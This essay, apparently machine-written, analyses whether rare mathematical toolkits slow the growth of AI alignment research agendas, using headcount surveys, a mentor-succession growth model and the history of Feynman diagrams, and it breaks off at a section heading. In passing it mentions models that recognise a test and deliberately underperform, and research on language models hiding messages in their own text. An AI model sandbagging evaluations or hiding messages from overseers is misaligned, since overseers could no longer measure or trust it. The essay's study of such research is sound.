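# Does the specialized toolkit of an alignment research agenda limit how fast it can grow?

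## The agendas compared and the claim to be tested

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers group themselves into research agendas, lines of work whose members share a problem and a set of methods and see themselves as part of the same effort. The agendas vary widely in size. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, one agenda has the equivalent of three people working on it full-time, and another has between 100 and 200.

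The agendas also differ in their toolkits, meaning the mathematics, software and working methods a person needs to know before contributing. Some use ordinary machine learning methods, which universities teach to large numbers of students every year. Others require algebraic geometry, or a theory of probability that only a handful of people know well. An unusual toolkit might therefore keep an agenda small.

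Suppose two agendas attract the same interest from potential recruits and the same money from funders. The claim to be tested is that the agenda whose toolkit is harder to find among recruits, or takes longer to learn, will grow more slowly.

Almost all the difficulty in testing the claim lies in holding interest and money fixed. The learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of aligned agents, has three people. In February 2025, *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) invited applications for a summer of supervised research. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, and all applicants had to have proved non-trivial original theorems. Kosoy reported that interest so far was modest and asked people who had decided against applying what had held them back.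 She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding. The agenda has a demanding toolkit, few applicants and no money, and we cannot tell from its headcount alone which of the three has kept it small.

In a later note on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, her overview of the agenda, Kosoy names competent researchers as the bottleneck, since there are more problems ready to work on than people to work on them. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* requested funding to find and train a third member for her two-person research group, but raised nothing. The shortage of trained researchers is therefore partly due to a lack of money to train them.

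A toolkit may also affect interest and money. A funder who cannot follow the mathematics may give less, and a student may avoid a subject that few employers recognise. The claim holds interest and money fixed, so it excludes these effects and could be false even if unusual toolkits hold agendas back by putting people off. This narrow version is still worth testing because, if it is true, the remedy is teaching and simplification, whereas a lack of interest or money would call for persuasion.

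A small headcount also doesn't show by itself that a specialized toolkit is limiting an agenda's growth. Arb Research estimated that only one to ten people work on testing whether language models can hide messages in their own text, yet an ordinary machine-learning researcher could run most of those tests.

### What the researchers do

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason. The best-known organization working on it has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A typical question is whether an agent that rewrites its own code will keep its original goals. Researchers mainly propose definitions and try to prove things about them. Alex Altair, who co-leads a small agent foundations group called Dovetail, finds it hard to see how an experiment would be relevant. The full title of Altair (2025),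 *Agent foundations*, describes the work as "not really math, not really science".

The learning-theoretic agenda asks similar questions but has its own framework. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and tries to repair its defects. No computer could run AIXI. An agent of this kind also learns reliably only if its initial hypotheses include the true description of the world, and the real world is too complicated for that. Kosoy's main answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. Researchers on this agenda spend their days proving theorems, often bounds on regret, which is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

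*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses a bet to compare an ordinary Bayesian with an infra-Bayesian agent. A bettor faces one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so the bet seems to be worth five cents on average. But an opponent who can predict both the truth and the bettor's answers chooses which question to ask. The bettor would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, the opponent can pick a question the bettor will get wrong, so the bettor loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes that its answer doesn't affect the truth keeps accepting the bet. The infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the opponent might be choosing, finds that betting loses money in the worst case, and declines.

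Many different settings of a neural network's parameters can perform equally well, and together they form a shape with creases and crossings, called singularities. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) uses algebraic geometry to work out how that shape affects what a model learns. Researchers at Timaeus, the group that applies the theory to alignment, hope to use it to catch dangerous capabilities or deceptive tendencies as they form during training. They train a small network, save copies along the way, and estimate the local learning coefficient of each copy. This number roughly measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the threshold for "nearly optimal" tightens. A sudden change in it can indicate that the network has reorganised itself.

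The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on heuristic arguments, which are ways to estimate what a network will do by analysing its internals, without a full proof. The work is motivated by the risk of rare catastrophes. As a visiting physicist explains in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), testing might show that a model misbehaves on at most one input in a million, but that rate is not low enough if billions of people will use the model for years. Nobody can run enough tests to establish a rate of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But someone who understood the model might show that catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below one in 10<sup>10</sup>, and multiply these to get a probability below one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

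ARC's current work centres on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. It states that for any network architecture, there is a method that uses the network's weights to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs would. In an overview for ARC, the physicist Mike Winer describes one such method for simple networks with random weights. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes summary statistics for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. The visiting physicist had expected something abstract but found people arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

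Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's internals to work out what computations it performs. One early finding was the induction head, a circuit that detects when a piece of text has appeared before and predicts that the same continuation will follow. A researcher runs a model on chosen inputs, records its internal activity, guesses which components matter, then alters those components and checks whether the output changes as expected.

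Model evaluations measure what AI systems can do and what they tend to do, so that developers and regulators know which precautions a system needs. Researchers write tasks, run models on them and read the results. Much of the skill is in judging why a model failed. The model may lack the ability, the researcher may have set up the task badly, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

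### How rare the mathematics is, and how unusual the software

These toolkits differ in how many people already know the mathematics and in how far the software departs from standard machine-learning practice (Python and a few widely used libraries). The placings below are judgements, and the middle rows could reasonably swap.

| Agenda | Mathematics, and who has it | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Statistics; most quantitative graduates | Standard Python |
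| Mechanistic interpretability | Linear algebra and some probability; most people trained in machine learning | Standard Python libraries, plus tools for inspecting networks |
| Heuristic arguments | Probability, combinatorics, complexity theory; theorists in several fields | Ordinary numerical code, in a supporting role |
| Agent foundations | Graduate mathematics from several areas; some mathematicians | Almost none |
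| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry together with Bayesian statistics; few people | Standard Python libraries |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Learning theory plus infra-Bayesianism; a handful of people | Almost none |

ARC's problems are hard, but the skills it looks for are not rare, since it recruits from computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics, which are large departments. Winer thinks the search for new estimators is a good task to hand out to academics, each of whom already understands some class of functions. He also says that ARC's questions about real-world data currently require too much background to hand out, so this classification holds for only part of the agenda. Dovetail recruits similarly. Its listing, *Research Fellowship (2026)*, mentions dynamical systems, probability, information theory and abstract algebra, and a notice from the Oxford Mathematical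 Institute (2026) asked for strong mathematical research ability "regardless of prior experience in AI safety".

Infra-Bayesianism is different because mathematics departments do not ordinarily teach it, but some of its rarity is due to terminology. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent of the framework's rule for updating beliefs. They expressed it as partial orders over policies, while Kosoy and her collaborator used convex sets of generalised measures. A decision theorist who has never heard the word "infra-Bayesianism" may therefore be closer to contributing than the table suggests, though combining that rule with reinforcement learning would still be new to them.

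Most of the six agendas need little specialized software. Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda need hardly any software, so a newcomer doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar system, but a good engineer has little to offer. The main exception was MIRI, which at one time recruited engineers to work in Haskell, a programming language that few machine-learning researchers use.

SLT shows the clearest difference between the two scales. Its theorems rest on mathematics that hardly anyone in machine learning has studied, yet its experiments use the same language and libraries as mechanistic interpretability. Its growth is therefore unusually informative. If rare mathematics slows an agenda regardless of its software, SLT should grow like the learning-theoretic agenda, but if ordinary software lets engineers contribute before they have mastered the theory, it should grow more like mechanistic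 interpretability.

ARC is a different kind of comparison because its aims overlap so much with those of interpretability. Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ambitious mechanistic interpretability is "quite similar to ARC's agenda". *Low probability estimation*, a write-up of a talk on ARC's research, suggests that the matching sampling principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The two agendas appeal to people for similar reasons and differ mainly in the skills they require, so comparing them controls for people's interest better than most comparisons would. It does not control for money, because interpretability has large teams inside AI companies.

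### What counts as growth

People say that an agenda is growing when it gains researchers, gains research groups or produces more results. Each of these can change without the others. For example, a team that splits in two adds a group but no researchers. Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel have a paper in PMLR's 2025 *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory*, and the 2026 *Conference Program* lists another by Kosoy, so the agenda was placing work at a leading venue with only a handful of staff. An ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the organisation was making its fastest theoretical progress since at least 2022, but that remark was about ideas, not hiring. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms, and the winners may advance the agenda without joining it.

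Headcount is the main measure of growth here, in full-time equivalents where estimates exist, because the claim concerns the supply of people. It is a crude measure of success, since one person who solves an agenda's central problem contributes more than fifty who do not. As AI systems take over more of the technical work, headcount will also become a less accurate measure of how much research gets done.

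A toolkit could slow the growth of headcount by four routes:

- It could lengthen the training lag, the years between starting as a mentee and being able to mentor others; Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with her trainees, gives an idea of how much there is to absorb.
- It could shrink the recruit pool, the people who already have most of the toolkit and might be willing to join: in Altair (2025), *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the reasons for rejecting applicants include too little mathematics and, for some, more than Altair could help with.
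- It could lower the conversion rate, the fraction of mentees who go on to mentor in the same agenda, a harder standard than the one Kosoy reports in *Agent foundations track in MATS*, where one of her scholars from the winter 2022 cohort of the MATS mentorship programme had taken a long-term research position.
- And it could limit places in training programmes, since only someone who has the toolkit can teach it: Kosoy intended to do most of the mentoring in her cancelled programme herself, and expected to accept between two and four people.

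## How large each agenda is and how fast it has grown

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese published one of the most detailed headcounts of the field. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each had working on AI safety. His technical list has 70 organisations and 645 FTE, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025.

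McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTE grew by 21% a year. The doubling time T is the number of years for which 1.21<sup>T</sup> = 2, so

T = ln 2 / ln 1.21 = 0.693 / 0.191 ≈ 3.6 years.

Other estimates are close. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would double it in 3.8 years. McAleese writes in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that his 2022 model had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year, which would double it in 2.8 years. His totals of about 300 technical FTE in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply a doubling time of three years.

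The 21% is less reliable than this agreement suggests. McAleese gives each organisation a single headcount and applies it to every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. His curve therefore reflects the founding of new organisations but not hiring by existing ones. Most organisations start small, so this makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. But his list includes only three organisations that have closed, and if it omits others, the omissions have the opposite effect.

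The field has also grown faster than the average since 2020. Yearly totals reconstructed from the founding dates are 50 FTE in 2010, 154 in 2020 and about 620 in 2025. The field therefore grew 12% a year in the first decade and 32% a year since, recently doubling about every two and a half years. An agenda that kept pace with the field would have quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

### Headcounts by agenda

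McAleese puts every organisation in one category. Adding up the active organisations in the categories that matter here gives the following totals.

| McAleese's category | Active FTE | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's group 12, Timaeus 8, Max Tegmark's group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Simplex 2, Decode Research 2 |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
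| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1 |
| Theoretical AI safety | 4 | Alignment Research Center 4 |

By this method, agent foundations shrank from 12 FTE in 2020 to eight, a drop of a third, while the field quadrupled. Ten of the original 12 were at MIRI, which ended its research in 2024 and turned to policy. Two of the remaining eight are at CORAL, Kosoy's group, and so belong to the learning-theoretic agenda, which leaves six for agent foundations proper.

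The interpretability total of 122 FTE includes 10 at Timaeus and Simplex, two groups that use unusual mathematics. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, and Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory of what a system has to keep track of to predict its future. Adding agent foundations and ARC to these two groups brings the total for agendas that need more than standard machine learning to 22 FTE. Evaluations and the rest of interpretability have 212, almost ten times as many.

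### Change between 2023 and 2025

McAleese gives only one headcount per organisation, so his data cannot show whether an existing group has grown. Arb Research's annual review is better for measuring growth because it has included FTE estimates for individual agendas three times. The second edition is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and the third covers the year to 30 November 2025. Any question marks in the table are the reviewers' own.

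| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Heuristic arguments | no estimate | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Developmental interpretability, including singular learning theory | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Mechanistic interpretability ("reverse engineering" in 2025) | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | no entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
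| Capability evaluations | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |

Three of these agendas have not come up earlier in this report. Natural abstractions is a theoretical programme, associated with John Wentworth, about whether different minds settle on the same concepts. Sparse coding is a branch of interpretability in which researchers split a network's internal activity into many features, hoping each will match a recognisable concept. Researchers on weak-to-strong generalization use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

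The learning-theoretic agenda, which is the smallest in the table and has the rarest toolkit, grew from two people to three over two years. At the field's average rate of 21% a year, it would have reached 2 × 1.21<sup>2</sup> = 2.9, so it kept pace with the field. This isn't evidence that it grows well, because one departure would have put it back at two, and two-year growth rates mean very little for a group this small.

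If mechanistic interpretability had grown from 80 people at the field's average rate, it would have had 117 by 2025, near the bottom of the estimated range of 100 to 200. It may or may not have grown faster than the field in these two years. The 2023 edition suggested, with low confidence, that the agenda probably already had its share of people, and much of its growth may have come before the series began.

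For theoretical agendas, the range of 1 to 10 is too wide to show any change smaller than tenfold. Alex Altair, whose group was listed with that range in a draft of the 2024 edition, replied in the comments to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that the right figure was two, averaged over the year. McAleese puts the same group, Dovetail, at five in 2025. If both are right, the group more than doubled in a year, which a range of 1 to 10 would not show. The estimate for evaluations is "100+", which would stay the same however much the subject grew. By 2025 evaluations had their own top-level section, with twelve entries.

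The estimated size of developmental interpretability went from 10 people to between 10 and 50, but a broader definition could account for most of the change. The 2023 and 2024 entries were about Timaeus. The 2025 entry, "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", also includes papers by people who study how language models change during training but do not use singular learning theory. McAleese lists Timaeus at eight FTE. These figures do not show whether Timaeus grew, and its hiring history is a better guide.

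Sparse coding has the clearest increase. Its 2024 and 2025 ranges overlap only at 50, so the agenda grew unless the figure was 50 in both years, and it may have grown several times over. Sparse coding shares the ordinary toolkit of mechanistic interpretability, so we would expect this growth if such a toolkit lets an agenda grow quickly.

### Agendas that do not fit

Weak-to-strong generalization makes that reading harder to accept. Its toolkit is at least as ordinary as that of sparse coding, since the basic experiment trains one language model on labels produced by another. Yet its estimated size fell from 10–50 to 2–20 in the same year. The ranges overlap, so the agenda may not have shrunk, but the lists of named researchers also suggest a decline. The 2024 entry listed eight people and the 2025 entry listed three, with only Nora Belrose on both. The agenda had close ties to OpenAI's Superalignment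 team, which broke up in 2024.

Other agendas with standard methods are also small. Arb Research estimates that 2 to 20 people train language models to describe their own internal workings, and that 1 to 10 study how to supervise AI systems that are improving other AI systems. Almost any machine-learning engineer could start working on either.

Guaranteed-safe AI is a counterexample in the other direction. It requires a system to supply evidence, ideally a proof, that its output meets a formal specification within a mathematical model of the world. Writing such specifications takes training in formal verification, which few machine-learning researchers have. Yet the agenda's estimated size was 10–50 in 2024 and 10–100 in 2025, well above any of the theoretical agendas in the table. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also records more than $10 million in publicly announced funding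 for it for 2023–24, compared with $700,050 for Timaeus and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda.

None of this refutes the claim that a specialized toolkit limits how fast an agenda can grow, because that claim assumes agendas with equal interest and money, which these plainly do not have. But the counterexamples do show that an ordinary toolkit is not enough to make an agenda large, and that an unusual one does not keep every agenda to a handful of people.

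### Errors in the data

McAleese's list has several mistakes. Its rows add up to 649 FTE, but it gives the total as 645. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. The list counts 15 active FTE for David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which the 2024 review had already listed as inactive. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical FTE, but the list gives 10.

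The omissions are probably larger than the mistakes. The same researcher pointed out that McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations left out academics who do safety work without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a proxy for the field. He had suspected, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academia was growing faster than the new organisations.

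Company staff are also undercounted. McAleese gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 90 technical FTE between them. Two years earlier, the 2023 review had guessed about 100 for just two of them, with 60 at Anthropic and 40 at DeepMind, and both companies have expanded since. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column, offers a newer and even rougher figure. It suggests that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would still be a few hundred people.

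Putting whole laboratories in a single category also distorts the comparison between agendas. All 40 of Anthropic's FTE count as interpretability, but Arb Research lists interpretability as one of thirteen safety teams at the company. Without Anthropic, the interpretability total falls from 122 to 82. Google DeepMind's 30 FTE all count as miscellaneous, though it also has an interpretability team, so the two errors partly cancel.

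Arb Research's estimates have different faults. The reviewers relied on public information and spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, up from about one hour in 2024. People can also appear under several agendas, as the reviewers explain in *Methodology*, their account of how they made the 2025 edition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, appears under at least five. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTE. The fourteen entries on understanding models from the inside add up to 384–934 FTE, three to eight times McAleese's interpretability total. Some of that gap comes from academics McAleese missed, but much of it must come from counting the same people repeatedly.

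Comparisons between editions are even weaker. The reviewers redraw their categories every year and describe the 2025 set as specific to that year. They collected about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explain the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." A higher estimate may therefore reflect a more thorough search. The estimate for the largest entry, on improving models by adjusting their outputs, fell from over 1,000 FTE to over 500 between the last two editions, and it is hard to believe that half of those people left. The entry on research at AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment work, also contained errors. A researcher there found invented titles for three of its outputs and a citation to a critique that does not exist.

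### Comparisons that survive

The large differences in size remain despite these uncertainties. The lowest reasonable figure for conventional interpretability is 72 FTE, which is McAleese's total without Anthropic, Timaeus or Simplex. The learning-theoretic agenda has three. Even if the true figure for interpretability were a third as large and the one for the learning-theoretic agenda three times as large, interpretability would still be more than twice the size. The same is true of evaluations. Including the people missing from these counts would probably widen the gap, because most academics and company staff who do safety work use standard machine-learning methods. The most likely exception is singular learning theory, since statisticians may be working on the mathematics without thinking of it as alignment.

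MIRI dates from 2000, while the oldest organisation in McAleese's interpretability category dates from 2021. Agent foundations had a long head start and is now roughly a tenth the size of interpretability, so interpretability must have grown much faster over the longer run, whatever happened between 2023 and 2025.

The small agendas can't be reliably ranked by size. McAleese puts ARC at four FTE, agent foundations at six without CORAL, and Timaeus at eight, and errors of a few people could change the order. Far more people know ARC's mathematics than Timaeus's. If an agenda's size fell steadily as its mathematics became rarer, ARC should be several times larger than Timaeus, but even these rough figures suggest it is no larger. There is a wide gap in headcount between agendas that use standard machine learning and those that need something more, but within the second group there is no clear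 relation between rarity and size.

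## How mentors produce more mentors, and what sets the doubling time

We can't tell from a headcount what limited an agenda's growth, so we need a model of how researchers train their successors. The simplest model treats research as an apprenticeship, in which only someone who already has the toolkit can pass it on. The number of people who become mentors this year therefore depends on how many mentors there were when those people started training.

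Four quantities set the pace:

- **s** is the number of mentees each mentor takes on per year.
- **f** is the conversion rate, the share of mentees who become mentors.
- **L** is the training lag, in years from mentee to mentor.
- **d** is the rate at which mentors leave. If d = 0.1, a mentor stays for ten years on average.

Let M(t) be the number of mentors at time t. The people who become mentors now started L years ago, when there were M(t − L) mentors to take them on, so new mentors arrive at a rate of s·f·M(t − L) per year. Over the same period d·M(t) mentors leave. The net change is therefore

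M′(t) = s·f·M(t − L) − d·M(t).

If the four quantities stay constant, growth settles into an exponential, with M(t) proportional to e<sup>rt</sup>. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by M(t) gives

r + d = s·f·e<sup>−rL</sup>.

The left side is the rate at which the agenda must produce mentors to replace those who leave and still grow at rate r, and the right side is the rate at which it actually produces them. The factor e<sup>−rL</sup> appears because a growing agenda was smaller L years ago and had fewer people to do the training. A few rounds of trial and error are enough to find r, and the doubling time is then 0.693/r. If mentors remain a constant share of the agenda's researchers, headcount doubles at the same pace.

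### Slow training and lost mentees

The cases below use illustrative values, and no agenda has published the data needed to replace them with real ones. Every case uses d = 0.1. If a mentor takes two mentees a year and a quarter of them become mentors, then s·f = 0.5.

| s·f | L (years) | r | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.16 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.12 | 5.7 |
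| 0.25 | 4 | 0.08 | 8.6 |

Starting from the top row, making training four times as long raises the doubling time from 2.5 years to 4.3, while losing half of the successful mentees instead raises it to 5.7. Slow training therefore limits an agenda's growth less than losing trainees does, and training people faster does little to make up for those losses.

A low conversion rate can turn an agenda's growth into decline, while slow training by itself can only delay growth. Growth stops when r = 0, and the equation then reduces to s·f = d, which does not include L. Over a whole career, a mentor produces s·f/d successors on average, which is 5 in the top half of the table and 2.5 in the bottom half. If that number falls below one, the agenda shrinks however quickly its mentees learn.

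A long lag still makes it harder for an agenda to keep its share of the field, which as a whole has grown by about 21% a year. To match that growth, an agenda with a one-year lag would need s·f = 0.35, and one with a four-year lag would need 0.62. Each mentor in the second agenda would therefore have to produce 77% more successors a year than each mentor in the first.

So far the calculation treats the four quantities as independent, but a demanding toolkit probably ties them together. Longer training gives people more time to drop out, so f falls as L rises. *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields* (Bettencourt, Castillo-Chávez and colleagues, 2006) includes a version of this in a model where learners pass through several stages before they can teach, and some leave at every stage. If 80% get through each of four stages, 41% of those who started remain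 at the end.

A longer lag L could slow growth even more if it also lowers s. Suppose a mentor can supervise two people at a time and must supervise each until they are fully trained. With a one-year lag, the mentor takes on two mentees a year, but with a four-year lag, only one every two years. If a quarter of them convert, s·f drops from 0.5 to 0.125, and the doubling time rises from 2.5 years to about 41. This is the most likely way for a difficult toolkit to almost stop an agenda from growing. But it depends on the agenda's own mentors doing the teaching. If newcomers spend three of the four years in ordinary university courses, they use none of the agenda's mentoring time during those years, and s need not fall at all.

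Mentors also choose how much to teach. *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work* (mariushobbhahn, 2022) describes senior researchers' time as a recurring bottleneck and asks how they should divide it. Mentoring takes time away from the agenda's own problems, which may be too urgent to leave until the agenda is larger. A shortage of applicants can also keep s low. Kosoy found only modest interest when she announced her mentorship programme, so more mentoring hours would not have helped much.

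### Hiring people who are already trained

An agenda can also hire people who learned the toolkit somewhere else. Suppose it hires h such people a year for each mentor it has, and that they can mentor as soon as they arrive. The equation becomes

r + d = s·f·e<sup>−rL</sup> + h.

The new term has no lag factor because outside hires arrive already trained. In the slowest case in the table, adding one outside hire a year for every five mentors (h = 0.2) cuts the doubling time from 8.6 years to 3.3. Converting twice as many of the agenda's own mentees into mentors would reduce it by less.

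This works until the recruit pool runs out. An agenda that starts with ten mentors hires two people a year at first, then more as it grows. If nobody new joins the pool, 50 willing people would last just under nine years, and 5,000 would last about 30. In practice, hiring would slow well before the pool was empty, and growth would then return gradually towards the 8.6-year doubling time that the agenda can manage alone.

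The rarity of a toolkit directly affects how many trained people an agenda can hire. Universities teach machine learning to more people every year, so an agenda that uses standard methods can keep hiring as long as it has money. For infra-Bayesianism, h is close to zero because almost everyone who knows it already works on it. Two agendas could therefore grow at very different speeds even if their mentors are equally good and their mentees are equally likely to stay.

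### A grantmaker's estimate

For comparison, the AI researcher Adam Gleave wrote in December 2020 that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year "while still providing adequate mentorship". He was answering questions from the public as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, especially on AI. He thought a larger pool of applicants would let these organisations pick better people but would not necessarily lead to more hires.

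An organisation growing 10% a year doubles in size in 7.3 years, and one growing 30% a year doubles in 2.6. The illustrative cases above give almost the same range of growth rates, 8% to 32% a year. Ordinary assumptions about mentoring are therefore enough to produce growth as slow as Gleave described, though this doesn't confirm the equation, because different inputs would give different rates.

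Gleave thought that new research fields are particularly hard to grow quickly. He had seen research taught successfully only through apprenticeships, such as doctorates, residencies and work alongside a more experienced team. Organisations could free up senior staff by having peers and assistants give more of the advice, but he doubted that this would more than double the growth rate. The equation gives a similar result for an agenda with a long lag. With L = 4 and s·f = 0.5, doubling the number of mentees per mentor raises r from 0.16 to 0.26, an increase of only about 60%, because the extra mentees don't contribute to growth until they finish training.

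He also pointed out that organisations which had scaled up successfully mostly drew on existing talent. Technology start-ups, for example, grow fast but don't teach each new hire to program from scratch. He suggested that junior people take a doctorate on any AI topic with a good supervisor and then move to safety work. He thought this might beat the 10–30% figure, after a wait of three to five years. In terms of the model, universities would cover L. This works for an agenda only if a doctorate in AI teaches most of its toolkit, which is true of mechanistic interpretability and much less true of the learning-theoretic agenda.

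In the Long-Term Future Fund discussion, Ozzie Gooen objected that the limit applies to a particular kind of organisation. He argued that the community kept trying to solve problems with small groups of experienced researchers, and that an engineering-heavy organisation might absorb far more people and money. Gleave agreed that growth rates vary a lot between fields. If Gooen is right, a toolkit of engineering skills has an advantage apart from the size of its recruit pool, since engineers may need less of a senior researcher's attention once hired.

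The 10–30% figure is one experienced person's impression, given without data. It also describes the growth of single organisations, and an agenda can grow faster than any of its organisations when people leave to found new ones. Gleave guessed that if organisations kept growing at that rate, they would outstrip the supply of talent within three to seven years, and recruits, rather than mentoring, would become the limit.

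### Luck in small groups

The growth equation describes average growth, which is a poor guide when an agenda has only three mentors. If each mentor produces an average of 1.2 successors over a career, the agenda should grow by 20% a generation. But some mentors will have no successors, and if that happens to enough of the early ones, nobody will be left to continue the agenda.

Let q be the probability that the line descending from one mentor eventually dies out. If that mentor has k successors, all k of their lines have to die out as well, which happens with probability q<sup>k</sup>. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent, fairly rare events), averaging over k gives

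q = e<sup>−1.2(1 − q)</sup>,

and the solution below one is q ≈ 0.69. Three founders' lines all die out with probability 0.69<sup>3</sup>, or about 32%. With ten founders the probability is about 2%. With three founders who average two successors each, it is under 1%.

The Poisson assumption understates the chance of dying out because it gives every mentor the same prospects. In the growth equation, mentors leave at a constant rate, so some leave after a year and others stay for decades. The number of successors therefore varies more between mentors, and q is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The lines of three founders all die out 58% of the time, even though the average number of successors is the same.

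The learning-theoretic agenda has three people, but the number of founding mentors may be closer to one, since Kosoy planned to do most of the mentoring herself. We don't know how many successors each mentor would produce on average. Unless that number is well above one, the agenda's survival over its first few decades will depend heavily on a few personal decisions, such as whether one trainee takes a job in industry. This kind of chance affects any agenda that starts small, but one with an ordinary toolkit can recover more easily because it can replace a lost mentor with someone from outside.

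We can therefore learn little about toolkits from a single small agenda. Even if rare mathematics had no effect on s, f, L or d, we would expect some agendas with three founders to grow quickly and others to die out.

### How Feynman diagrams spread

Richard Feynman's diagrams are a well-documented case of an unfamiliar toolkit that started with one person and succeeded. In the 1940s, theoretical physicists were struggling with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with electrons and other charged particles. A calculation in this theory adds up all the ways an interaction might happen, and beyond the first approximation there could be hundreds of terms, many of them infinite. The diagrams helped physicists keep track of these terms. A physicist draws every distinct way the particles can exchange photons, replaces each line and corner with a fixed mathematical factor,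 and adds up the results. When two electrons exchange two photons, for example, there are nine diagrams.

The historian David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* describes Feynman's first presentation of the diagrams, to 28 theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. He spoke at the end of a long day, and nobody seemed able to follow him. Several listeners asked what rules governed the drawings. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the subject, had to ask repeatedly for coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs were still exchanging letters to find out why each of them got a different answer to the same calculation.

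Freeman Dyson changed this. He had spent months talking with Feynman, and in the summer of 1948 he also spent time with Julian Schwinger, who had a rival method without diagrams. That autumn he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the new director, Robert Oppenheimer, was bringing in more young theorists on two-year stays. Dyson soon submitted a paper proving that the two methods were equivalent, and a longer one that winter. The papers explained step by step how to draw the diagrams and turn them into equations, and they came out before Feynman's own. Eleven other young theorists were at the institute, and because their building was unfinished, they and Dyson spent much of the term crowded into one office. He taught them to use the diagrams by setting up joint calculations.

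When the postdocs left for teaching jobs, they trained their own students. Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. Dyson or one of his apprentices had trained the great majority of them, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. The Princeton postdocs and the students and colleagues they trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles. Over 80% of the authors were still graduate students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, while older physicists, Kaiser writes, "simply did not 're-tool.'"

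Printed instructions were not enough to spread the diagrams. Whole departments that had no contact with the network did not use them for years after Dyson's rules had appeared. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method. Kaiser, Ito and Hall conclude in *Spreading the tools of theory* that theorists acquire skills in much the same way as experimentalists do.

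The number of users doubled roughly every 1.8 years, counting from the twelve young theorists in Princeton in late 1948 to the 114 authors by the end of 1954. Under the growth equation, with a one-year lag and nobody leaving, each user would have had to produce a new one about every two years, a modest rate for a young professor with graduate students. But the count is cumulative and includes people who had since moved on to other things, so the number of active users must have grown more slowly.

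### Epidemic models of the same history

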